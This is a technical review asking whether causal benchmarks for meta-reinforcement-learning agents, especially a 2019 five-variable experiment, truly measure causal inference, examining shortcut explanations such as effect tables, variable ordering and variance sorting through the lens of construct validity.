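# Do causal benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents measure causal learning?

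## Causal models, agents that learn to learn, and valid tests

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. A causal benchmark for reinforcement learning tests whether an agent can work out causes and effects in an environment it has not met before. Software randomly generates a new causal system for each episode, which is one bounded run of the task. The agent's score is the reward it collects over many episodes.

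Suppose an agent faces five variables with unknown causal links, as in one experiment from 2019. It can set one variable at a time and observe the others, and it then earns a reward for picking the variable with the highest value. After long training, it scores well even on systems it has not seen before. It may have inferred which variables cause which. It may instead have remembered what happened each time it set a variable, and chosen accordingly. Or the process that generates the systems may produce certain patterns more often, so that a fixed rule of thumb earns most of the reward. Agents of all three kinds could earn the same score, but they would behave differently once the task changed.

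### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows from each direct cause to its effects, without cycles. A structural causal model adds an equation and a noise term for each variable, which fix its value from its direct causes. The noise stands for everything outside the model. An invented example with three variables is enough to show how this works:

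A = noise
B = A + noise
C = 3A − B + noise

The three noise terms are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. Arrows run from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. Raising A by one unit raises C by 3 along the direct arrow, but it also raises B by 1, which lowers C by 1. The total effect of A on C, summed over both directed paths, is therefore 2.

A is also a confounder, a common cause of B and C. Because of it, high values of B accompany high values of C, even though raising B lowers C. Suppose an observer sees that B is 2. B is the sum of A and a noise term with the same spread, so on average each contributes half, and the best guess for A is 1. C then averages 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. Now suppose an experimenter sets B to 2. This intervention, written do(B=2), cuts the arrow from A to B, so A still averages zero and C averages 3 × 0 − 2 = −2.

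*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with the same reversal. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, who never recover, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery by a fixed amount. If that amount is ten percentage points, the recovery rates in the clinic's records are 0% under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1. The recovery rate would be 40% if everyone received treatment 0 and 30% if everyone received treatment 1.

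Even unlimited observation may not determine the causal graph. Observational data mainly show which variables are independent given others, and different graphs can imply the same independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. The chain A→B→C, the reversed chain, and the fork in which B causes both A and C all imply that A and C are independent once B is known. In the numerical example, an arrow joins every pair of variables, so there are no independences to find, and all six orderings of the three variables fit the observations equally well. An agent that can set B and sees that A does not change gains evidence that B does not cause A, which it could not get from observation alone.

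Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what we can infer from an observation, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention questions are about the result of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will cure my headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites the formal version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, under which two models can give the same answers to every question at a lower level but different answers at a higher one.

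The example also illustrates the counterfactual level. Suppose one run yields A = 1, B = 2 and C = 2. The equation for C implies that its noise was 1, so if someone had set B to 0 in that run, C would have been 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. Average effects alone do not give this number, because C averages 0 across many runs with do(B=0).

An agent that acts is already gathering information at the level of intervention, and it can do so without drawing any graph. It can keep an effect table, a stored record of what every variable did when each variable was set. For the example, the averages are these:

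| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| do(B=1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| do(C=1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table is enough to choose between setting A and setting B in order to raise C, but it can give wrong answers about combinations. Setting A to 1 and B to 0 together makes C average 3, while adding up the separate effects gives 2, because the recorded effect of A includes a loss through B that setting B to 0 blocks. Someone who worked out the graph from the same table could get the right answer. Park and Lee similarly point out that a structural causal model connects the effects of different actions and can help answer questions that a list of unrelated rewards does not.

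### Learning within an episode

If the causal system stayed the same in every episode, an agent could find the best action over many trials and store it in its network weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A test on that system would measure memory. Benchmark designers therefore randomise the system so that the answer from one episode doesn't help in the next. In *Alchemy* (2021), a video game built for this purpose, the hidden causal structure changes with every game.

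Training for tests of this kind is usually meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns quickly within each new one. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, and learning each from scratch would be slow and perhaps dangerous, so the robot practises in many kitchens until it is good at finding its way around a new one. The outer loop of learning slowly changes the network's weights over the whole of training, and the inner loop is the fast learning within one episode, with the weights fixed. The task distribution is the random process that supplies the tasks, whether kitchens or causal systems.

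*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a network can learn while its weights stay fixed. The researchers used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and fed it its own last action and the reward that followed. One task was a slot machine with two levers, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The network trained on 20,000 such machines, with 100 pulls on each. The researchers then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new machines. Its best versions lost less reward than two standard algorithms for the problem, but more than the Gittins index, an optimal Bayesian strategy. Hand-built policies with known abilities are called reference agents, and they help in interpreting a score. When the researchers withheld the reward signal, performance fell to chance, as one would expect if the network had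 been learning from its pulls.

In a variant, Wang and colleagues linked the levers, so that if one gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p. Each pull therefore gave information about both levers, which standard algorithms ignore but a trained network can use. Wang and colleagues describe the learned procedure as "configured to exploit structure in the training domain", which makes meta-reinforcement learning attractive but also makes benchmark scores hard to interpret. A network trained only on linked levers would probably switch when one lever rarely gave a reward, but switching gains nothing on a machine with two bad levers. Beck and colleagues warn more generally that fitting a learning procedure to its training tasks may reduce its ability to generalise to others.

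Causal benchmarks have this problem too. Their designers often test agents on causal graphs held out from training, but any regularities in the generator are likely to appear in both the training and test graphs.

### Construct validity

Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Psychologists encountered the difference between a test score and the trait being tested long ago, because they were testing traits that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called a postulated attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

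Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they need to consider rival explanations, which are ways to earn the score without the ability or trait the test is meant to measure. For example, high scorers may care more about academic success. Cronbach and Meehl would then check, for instance, whether the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of tenseness and whether they are unrelated to career aims. They also recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, because pupils who fail a mathematics test by misreading the questions may not be bad at mathematics.

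Several kinds of evidence bear on construct validity, and each has a counterpart for causal benchmarks.

- Content evidence shows that the test items are a fair sample of the relevant domain, here the kinds of causal system and causal question that matter.
- Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with those from a different method of measuring the same attribute, for instance asking the agent to report the graph.
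- Discriminant evidence shows that scores do not agree too closely with tests of something else, such as memory.
- Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast a later outcome of interest, such as success in an unfamiliar environment.

Convergent and discriminant validation go back to Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of a test of general mental alertness. The scores therefore gave little evidence of a separate social intelligence.

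AI benchmarks often lack evidence of this sort. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for large language models. They narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 445, which 29 experts read and coded. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, a figure that includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The coding took judgement, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed.

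Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) remark in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through this kind of validation, though they did not count them. To look for convergence and discrimination themselves, they ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting trouble, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe ambiguous situations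 in which the right answer is that one cannot tell, so a model may fail because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

Desai and colleagues add that a single dimension of general ability may drive many of these correlations, and that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may reflect concepts with several parts. Both studies concern language models, so the percentages do not apply to causal benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents. The BBQ result is still a useful warning, because that test's label also seemed reasonable until someone compared its scores with those from other tests.

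### Three readings of a high score

The most ambitious interpretation of a high score on unseen causal systems is that the agent infers a causal model during each episode. It uses its observations and interventions to learn which variables directly affect which others, and something about the equations that relate them, then uses this model to choose actions. Such an agent should handle combinations of settings it has never tried and new goals in the same system.

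On the more modest effect-table reading, the agent tries its actions, remembers the outcomes and repeats what worked. This is causal learning at Pearl's level of intervention, and it gives the agent a world model in the broad sense of information in an agent from which the effects of actions in its environment can be predicted. But the agent has no account of how those effects are related, and a test can't detect this if it only rewards actions the agent has already tried.

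A shortcut is a rule that earns reward only because of a regularity in the task distribution. If a task generator gave the first variable the most outgoing arrows, an agent that always set that variable might do well while learning almost nothing in the episode. Its score would drop sharply under a generator without this regularity, whereas an effect table would still be as reliable as the experiments used to build it.

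Real agents may not fit neatly into these types. Training can produce a meta-learned heuristic, an inner-loop rule that approximates correct inference on typical tasks and fails on others. For example, an agent might keep an effect table and correct for indirect effects through one intermediate variable, but not through two. It would infer the arrows correctly in most small graphs but make errors on long chains. Whether to call this a poor causal model or a good heuristic is partly a matter of taste, and the difference may be one of degree. Cronbach and Meehl similarly wanted investigators to state the degree of a test's validity rather than call it valid or invalid.

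One way to measure how much of a causal system an agent has learned is to have it report the system it believes it is in and score mechanism recovery, which is how closely the reported graph and equations match the true ones. A common measure for the graph is directed-edge F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the agent reports). If an agent reports four arrows, three of them correct, in a system with six, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.6.

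## A recurrent agent tested on unseen causal graphs, and a simpler explanation of its score

The five-variable experiment mentioned at the start comes from *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether an agent could learn to reason about causes from rewards alone, with no notion of causality built in. They used the method from the slot-machine experiments, training a recurrent network on many tasks and then testing it on new ones with its weights frozen.

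### The task

Every episode had a new linear system of five variables. For each pair of variables, the software drew a weight of −1, 0 or 1 for the arrow from the earlier variable to the later one, with 0 meaning no arrow. Five variables make ten pairs, so there were 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. Each variable was the weighted sum of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One variable with no causes of its own was always hidden from the agent, so it could act as a hidden confounder of the other four.

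Each episode had four information steps and a quiz. In the version with interventions, the agent chose a visible variable on each information step, the environment set it to +5, and the agent saw the values of all four visible variables. For the quiz, the environment set a random visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Dasgupta and colleagues used −5 so that the agent could not do well by memorising what had happened at +5.

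The agent was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, with 192 units. At each step it received the visible values, its own last action and the last reward. The researchers trained it with an actor-critic method, in which the network also predicts future reward, and training makes an action more likely when the reward exceeds the prediction. They tested it on 408 held-out graphs, which included 12 random graphs and every graph with the same shape as one of these but different labels. Each graph had four possible quiz settings, which made 1,632 episodes. They averaged the rewards of eight trained copies of each agent.

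Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four visible variables is set to −5 and the others average zero. An agent that avoids the set variable but otherwise picks at random earns about 0. The researchers also trained two simple learners without memory. One learned a fixed value for each action and averaged −1.247, close to the score for random picking. The other could also use its current input, which included the quiz announcement, and averaged 0.080, close to the score for avoiding the set variable. An agent therefore needs information from earlier in the episode to score well above zero.

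### Observing, intervening and imagining

The first experiment allowed no interventions. Some agents saw only ordinary samples from the system. Another, the conditional agent, chose a variable and saw a sample from the cases in which that variable happened to equal 5. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies*, a workshop paper by Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues from later that year, compares the conditional agent's samples to the cancer rates of people who already smoke heavily, not to the rates in a trial that assigns people to smoke.

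The researchers compared the conditional agent with a reference agent, the optimal associative baseline. This baseline uses the exact value of every correlation in the system but treats the quiz's intervention as an observation. In an invented example, A lowers both B and C, and B lowers C, all with weight −1. When the quiz sets B to −5, A stays near 0 and C averages 5. But if B had reached −5 on its own, A would probably be about 2.5, which would pull C down to 2.5. The baseline predicts 2.5 for both A and C, so its predictions give no basis for choosing C. If it guesses between them, it earns 2.5 on average instead of 5.

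The conditional agent earned more than this baseline (p = 0.00006, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good). It did so only when the variable in the quiz had a direct cause. We would expect this pattern from causal inference, because setting a variable that has no causes has the same consequences as observing it at that value. According to the workshop paper, the advantage also appeared only when there was no hidden confounder. When there is one, observations alone generally can't determine the causal effect.

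In the second experiment, the agent could intervene. Its overall lead over the conditional agent was small and missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.06), but the lead was clear in episodes where the hidden variable confounded the variable in the quiz (p = 0.00001). In the workshop paper, which rescales the scores so that exact causal reasoning earns 1, the interventional agent scores close to the optimum in both kinds of episode.

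The third experiment used a counterfactual question. The environment reused the noise from the last information step in the quiz, so the agent had to say which variable would have been highest in that step if the environment had made a different intervention. Agents trained on this version earned more reward than the interventional agents (p = 0.00002). The gain came from episodes in which several variables tied for the highest average, so that only the noise determined which was highest. When one variable had a clearly higher average, the two kinds of agent did equally well.

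In all three experiments, agents that chose their own information actions outscored agents whose information actions were random, perhaps partly because random choices often repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned to select informative interventions, use them to resolve hidden confounders, and make counterfactual predictions. They wrote that the conditional agent had learned to perform do-calculus, Pearl's rules for deriving the effects of interventions from observations. To their knowledge, this was the first direct demonstration that causal reasoning can arise from model-free reinforcement learning, which gives an agent neither a model of its environment nor a procedure for building one. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) cites this work as evidence that meta-learned agents can infer causes from passive data, choose useful experiments and answer counterfactual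 questions.

### A lookup rule that earns the interventional score

Dasgupta and colleagues are more cautious in the workshop paper, where they describe "a form of causal reasoning" and point out a regularity in the task. If the agent has already set the quiz variable during the information steps, the quiz values are the negative of the values it saw then, apart from noise. They suggest that this may be why the interventional agent did better than the conditional agent even without confounding, where the conditional agent could in theory have done as well.

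Neither paper works out how much reward this regularity is worth. The derivation that follows is original and not theirs.

T(j→i) is the total effect of variable j on variable i. In a linear system whose noise averages zero, setting j to x gives i an average value of x × T(j→i), so the average response to −5 is the negative of the average response to +5. An agent with four information steps can set each visible variable once and store the results in a four-by-four table of effects. In the quiz, the agent looks up the row for the announced variable, flips the signs and picks the largest value.

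In the example with A, B and C, setting B to +5 leaves A near 0 and moves C to about −5. When the quiz sets B to −5, the agent flips the signs, predicts that C will be about 5, and picks C. It avoids the associative baseline's mistake without using any information about whether A causes B or anything else.

Noise hardly affects the reward this rule earns. The weights are −1, 0 or 1, so every total effect is a whole number and the averages in the table are multiples of 5. Even with every possible arrow present, the noise in one entry has a standard deviation of at most 0.47, so it will almost never reverse the order of two variables whose averages differ. If two variables tie, either choice earns the same on average. The lookup rule therefore earns practically the same reward as the optimal cause-effect baseline, a reference agent to which Dasgupta and colleagues gave the true graph and weights.

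The quiz value of −5 prevents the agent from repeating whatever was highest at +5, but the agent could still learn to reverse the order, and training would reward this in nearly every episode. The rule also explains the result for confounded variables. An intervention cuts the arrow from the hidden variable, so the entries in that row are correct whether or not the agent detects a confounder.

The researchers repeated the experiment with larger and non-linear systems, but a lookup rule could work on both. The larger systems had six variables, which allows about 14 million possible systems. The agents ranked in the same order as before, and an effect table would need only one more row and column. In the non-linear systems, each cause with value x contributed in proportion to x + x², which is 30 for a cause at +5 and 20 for a cause at −5. A variable with that single cause therefore moves in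 the same direction both times, and an agent trained on such systems could copy the sign from its table instead of flipping it. Longer chains distort the sizes more, and the rule would be less exact than in the linear task.

This shows that the trained network's interventional score would be much the same if it had used an effect table, but not that it used one.

### What the associative baseline rules out

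The rule does not explain the conditional agent's success. That agent's records came from selected observations, which have the same symmetry in a linear system, where the values expected on seeing B at −5 are the negatives of those expected on seeing it at +5. Looking up a conditional row and flipping its signs would therefore produce the same choices as the associative baseline, or slightly worse ones because of noise. The conditional agent beat that baseline, so it must have done more than apply the rule.

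The baseline had the exact correlations, whereas the agent had only four samples, so better knowledge of correlations can't explain the agent's lead. The comparison shows that the agent did more than treat interventions as observations. It may have compared several records to infer which variables were causes, although the generator's fixed order of variables is a simpler clue.

Beating the same baseline would be much weaker evidence of causal inference in the interventional agent. That agent receives records of interventions rather than correlations, and an agent that simply looked up effects in a table of those records would beat the baseline too. The conditional agent's lower score is therefore better evidence of causal inference than the interventional agent's nearly perfect one.

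### Copying the noise in the counterfactual quiz

A table of average effects can't break ties that depend on the noise in a particular step. But the agent also saw the last information step, which shows much of the answer. This derivation also comes from neither paper.

Let u(i) be the value that variable i would have had in the last information step if nothing had been set. If the agent set variable j to +5, then i took the value

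u(i) + T(j→i) × (5 − u(j)).

The quiz keeps the noise but sets variable k to −5 instead. Now i takes the value

u(i) + T(k→i) × (−5 − u(k)).

If neither j nor k affects i, both total effects are zero and i has the value u(i) both times, so the agent only needs to copy the last value it saw.

Suppose A causes B with weight 1, while C and D have no connections. In the last information step, the agent sets B to +5 and sees C at 0.12 and D at −0.07. In the quiz, it picks a node and earns the value that node would have had in that step if A had been −5. B would have been close to −5, but C and D would have kept their values. C and D have the same average value, so an interventional agent can only guess between them. An agent that remembers the last step picks C and earns 0.12.

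Many ties are of this kind. Dasgupta and colleagues note in the workshop paper that the tied maximum is close to 0 in most cases, as it is for variables that the quiz intervention does not affect. But copying alone fails if the last information step disturbed one of these variables. An agent can reduce the problem by ending with an intervention that has few effects. If it sees the variables in the generator's order, it can always end by setting the final variable, which has no outgoing arrows. All the other variables then show their undisturbed values, and the agent can use the second formula to compute their quiz values from the effect table and the last observation, without a graph.

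Agents can gain only a little reward by using the noise. With two unconnected variables, choosing the one with the higher noise term earns about 0.06 on average, compared with 5 for finding a variable that the intervention raises by one full step. The low p-value shows that the counterfactual agents used the noise reliably, which is possible even when the gain is small.

Copying noise is still counterfactual prediction in Pearl's sense. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) studies it in networks trained on sequences of number pairs. In each sequence, y equals βx plus noise, and β changes from one sequence to the next. The network sees up to a few dozen pairs, then has to predict what y would have been in one of them if x had been different. The correct answer is the old y plus β times the change in x, so the network has to estimate β and carry the noise over. A transformer,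 the kind of network behind modern language models, learned the task best, but an LSTM and two other recurrent networks also learned it. The arrow ran from x to y in every sequence, so there was no causal graph to infer. Success on a counterfactual quiz can therefore show that an agent reuses noise correctly without showing much about whether it can work out a graph.

### From the table back to the graph

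Dasgupta and colleagues can reasonably reply to the lookup explanation that an agent has learned something causal if it chooses experiments, remembers their results and applies them to a new setting. Its table contains knowledge of what interventions do, which the associative baseline lacks even if its correlations are exact. It would be unfair to call this strategy a trick, since a scientist who runs four experiments and records the results does the same thing.

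With linear effects, the table also determines the graph among the visible variables. In a chain A→B→C where both weights are 1, the table shows that a one-unit increase in A raises both B and C by 1, and a one-unit increase in B raises C by 1. The path through B accounts for all of A's effect on C (1 × 1 = 1), so there is no direct arrow from A to C.

The same subtraction works for all variables at once. If T is the matrix of total effects, with ones on the diagonal, then the matrix of direct weights is W = I − T⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The hidden variable doesn't interfere, because it has no causes and so no directed path between visible variables can pass through it. Its own arrows do not appear in the averages. Dasgupta and colleagues gave the agent four information steps because, without noise, one intervention on each visible variable is generally the minimum needed to resolve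 the causal structure.

The table and the graph therefore contain the same information about average effects among the visible variables. They differ in whether the agent does the subtraction. If a quiz sets one variable at a time, the agent doesn't need to subtract, because the answer is already in one row of the table.

### Setting two variables at once

A quiz with two simultaneous interventions can separate the two strategies. Take the same chain and add a variable D with no connections. The quiz sets A to 5 and B to −1, and the agent must choose between C and D, the two variables that remain free. An agent with an effect table might scale the row for B from 5 to −1 and add it to the row for A. This is the invented quiz, with noise left out:

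| | C | D | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table row for A = 5 | 5 | 0 | | |
| Table row for B = 5, rescaled to B = −1 | −1 | 0 | | |
| Prediction from adding the rows | 4 | 0 | C | −1 |
| Prediction from the graph | −1 | 0 | D | 0 |

As in the earlier three-variable example, adding the rows counts an effect of A even though setting B blocks it. An agent with the graph infers that C depends only on B, so it picks D.

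Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson (2014), in *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data*, show that in a linear system, the effect of one variable when others are also set is the sum of the effects along the directed paths that do not pass through those others. In their example, the first of six variables has a total effect of 1.49 on the last. Three of the four paths pass through the second variable, so when an experimenter sets that one too, the effect falls to 0.99. Nandy and colleagues had genetics in mind, where researchers may want to predict the effect of disabling two or three genes together. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so a complete table of them is impractical.

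Failing the two-variable quiz would be good evidence that an agent adds up rows, provided it can interpret the question. An agent trained only on single interventions might fail because it has never seen two announced together. Training on double interventions would remove that problem, but the agent might then learn to subtract one indirect path and still fail on longer chains. A careful experiment would train the agent on some pairs and chain lengths and test it on others.

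Passing this test would not prove that the agent had learned the whole graph. *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* (2020) proves that, for a class of systems with additive, normally distributed noise, observations and single-variable interventions are enough to determine the average result of setting all the candidate causes at once, even with hidden confounders. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) reaches a similar result when each cause contributes separately to the outcome, and its method does not use the causal relations among those causes. An agent could therefore predict C correctly from the separate contributions of A and B without knowing whether A causes B. It would still know more than an agent that adds up rows, because it would have distinguished A's direct contribution from its total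 effect.

### Later studies

Independent checks of the original result are scarce. The programmer threewisemonkeys-as (2021) posted a reimplementation, *causal-meta-rl*, with extra experiments meant to evaluate the central claim, but the project's description gives no results. Other researchers have mostly changed the task, and some of their changes are relevant to the effect table.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, including Dasgupta and Wang, come closest to testing it in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). Their agent also explored five variables, but it then had to choose the intervention that would most raise a given target. It learned by imitating an expert instead of from rewards. In training, variable D never affected variable E. In the test, D strongly affected E, and the agent still earned close to the optimal reward.

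Lampinen and colleagues recognised that simpler rules could earn some of this reward, so they compared the agent's choices with those of several such rules. Their "change" rule, an effect table with a sign flip, picks the intervention that moved the target most during exploration and reverses it if the target moved down. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any of these rules.

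This is real evidence against a crude lookup, but the main version of the task put the change rule at a disadvantage by shrinking negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose one intervention moves the target to −0.8 and another moves it to 2. The change rule repeats the second and gets 2. But the first, if reversed, would give 4, because the −0.8 was −4 before shrinking. An agent with an effect table and some experience of the shrinking could allow for this without any graph. Lampinen and colleagues do not raise this objection.

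They also ran a fully linear version, where the objection doesn't apply. The simple rules came closer to the expert there, but the agent still matched the expert somewhat better than they did. Without noise, the change rule would always find the best intervention in a linear task, so its errors come from relying on single noisy trials. The agent must have used its observations more efficiently. It may have worked out the graph, which lets evidence about one arrow improve the estimates of several total effects, or it may have allowed for noise in some other way.

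Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022), in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, trained an agent to recover the causal graph itself, which they remark was not the main task for Dasgupta and colleagues. Their agent can intervene, or it can add, delete or reverse an arrow in its estimate of the graph. At the end it loses a point for each difference from the true graph. An agent that drew an arrow wherever its effect table showed an effect would lose a point on the chain A→B→C, because it would add an arrow from A to C. This reward therefore makes the subtraction worthwhile, at least in systems that have indirect effects.

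Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, questions the actions given to the agent instead. Animals and robots do not have a separate action for setting each variable, and an agent can learn what its own actions do without any general idea of an intervention. Lansdell therefore built a small escape room in which one of three buttons opens a door. The agent first watches an object bounce around and occasionally press the buttons. It then has too few moves to try every button, so a table of its own actions' effects would be useless. It has to use what it saw to choose its actions, although going to wherever the object was when the door opened would probably be enough.

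## What a held-out causal graph does and does not hold out

Dasgupta and colleagues kept their test graphs out of training, so an agent could not get its score by recalling the answer for a familiar system. It could still use anything the training and test systems had in common. Designers can change several things between training and testing, and each change rules out a different alternative explanation for the score.

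| New in the test | Rival explanation it removes | Changed in the five-variable test? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Memory of exact readings | Yes |
| Weights | Memory of whole systems | New combinations of the same three values |
| Numbering of the variables | Clues from a variable's position | Apparently not |
| Graph shape | Memory of particular graphs | Yes |
| Number of variables or density of arrows | Rules tuned to one size or density | No |
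| Kind of equation | Rules that fit only the training equations, such as flipping signs | No |
| Kind of intervention | Looking up one row of an effect table | No |

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. An agent that fills in a new effect table in every episode will cope with new noise, weights, numbering and shapes, so success on all four tests is no evidence against its using such a table. An agent that follows a fixed rule about positions will cope with new shapes but not with a new numbering.

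### Twelve shapes and one numbering

Dasgupta and colleagues held out every numbering of the variables in their 12 test shapes, so an agent was never tested on a training graph with two variables swapped.

For nearly every test graph, the agent had probably trained on systems whose graphs differed from it by a single arrow. Adding or removing one arrow always changes a graph's shape, and only 12 shapes were missing from training.

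The generator draws arrows only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so the numbering also reveals the direction of every arrow. Neither the original paper nor the workshop paper mentions shuffling the numbers, and the original calls the hidden variable X1 and the visible ones X2 to X5. If the agent always sees the values in this order, it never has to find out which of two related variables is the cause. Of the 29,281 possible causal graphs on five numbered variables, only 1,024 have all their arrows running from lower to higher numbers.

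An agent could exploit this with a simple rule, which is this report's suggestion and comes from neither paper. When the quiz sets a variable, the agent predicts zero for every variable that comes before it and uses correlations to predict every variable that comes after it.

In the earlier example, A lowers B and C, B lowers C, and the quiz sets B to −5. The optimal associative baseline predicts 2.5 for both A and C, so it has to guess between them. The order rule also predicts 2.5 for C but predicts zero for A, so it picks C and earns 5. The baseline uses the exact correlations but not the order. A learner that uses the order could beat it with only four samples, because the order helps more than the extra precision.

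The order rule would also produce much of the pattern that Dasgupta and colleagues found. Their conditional agent, which could only observe, beat the baseline only when the quiz variable had a direct cause. A variable with no causes is uncorrelated with everything before it, so the baseline already predicts zero for the earlier variables, and the order rule makes the same choices. The agent also had no advantage when there was a hidden confounder. A learner that knows the order can find the weights of the direct arrows by regressing each variable on all the earlier ones, but a hidden confounder distorts those weights.

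This weakens the best evidence for causal inference in the experiment. An effect table could not explain the conditional agent's lead, but knowledge of the order could explain much of it. The agent would still have learned a causal fact, that setting a variable does not change the variables before it. People use time order similarly. In the workshop paper, Dasgupta and colleagues count agents' ability to adapt to the statistical structure of their environment as an advantage, and they report preliminary evidence that their agents did so. But an agent that relies on the order has learned the direction of the arrows in training and does not need to infer it during the episode.

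The paper reports 408 test graphs, which does not fit this account exactly. If all arrows follow the numbering and the signs of the weights are part of the shape, the shape with the most possible numberings has two separate arrows, one positive and one negative, and an unconnected fifth variable. Both arrows point from a lower number to a higher one in a quarter of the 120 ways to number five variables, which gives 30 numberings. Twelve shapes would therefore give at most 360 test graphs. Dasgupta and colleagues may have ignored signs when they grouped the graphs, or they may have renumbered some test graphs in a way that breaks the order. The first is more likely because they describe the groups as parts of the set of 59,049 ordered systems. Their code could show which they did, but no public copy seems to exist.

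Researchers could also settle it by shuffling the numbers in every episode, in training as well as in the test, and seeing whether the conditional agent still beats the baseline. Shuffling them only in the test would show whether the existing agent relies on position, but a failure would not show that the agent could not have learned without that clue.

### Six variables and non-linear equations

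The six-variable and non-linear versions of the experiment may not test transfer to unfamiliar systems, because neither paper says whether the researchers retrained their agents for these versions. They must have retrained them for the six-variable version. The network has two inputs and two actions for each visible variable, so a network built for four visible variables cannot take in a fifth.

The workshop paper describes the non-linear comparison as one between agents trained with different data, which suggests new training there too, although a network trained on linear systems could at least have run on the non-linear ones. If so, the results show that the training method also works on larger and less regular systems, but not that an agent can handle a size or kind of equation it never trained on.

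Both versions also lack the most important comparison, between the conditional agent and an associative baseline. Dasgupta and colleagues left the conditional agent out of the non-linear experiment because its samples were hard to calculate. The six-variable results include a conditional agent but no associative baseline.

### Variances that reveal the order

Even with shuffled numbers, simulated data can reveal the causal order. For example, the chain A→B→C could have both weights equal to 1 and the noise from the five-variable experiment, which has variance 0.1² = 0.01. A consists only of its own noise, so its variance is 0.01. B adds a second noise term and has variance 0.02, and C adds a third and has variance 0.03. Sorting the variables by variance then recovers the order without any interventions.

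Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) named this property varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph). Varsortability is the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from, with ties counting as half. All three paths in the chain lead to a higher variance, so its varsortability is 1. In the example where A lowers B and C and B lowers C, A's two effects on C cancel, and B and C have the same variance. Three of the four paths lead to a higher variance and the fourth is a tie, which gives 3.5/4, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 means the variances contain no information about the order.

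Common ways of generating test systems produce high varsortability. If A is the only cause of B and the arrow has weight w, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of B's own noise. This must be higher than A's variance whenever the absolute value of w is at least 1. Reisach and colleagues drew positive and negative weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, which resembles common practice. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear systems and more than 0.71 in commonly used non-linear ones.

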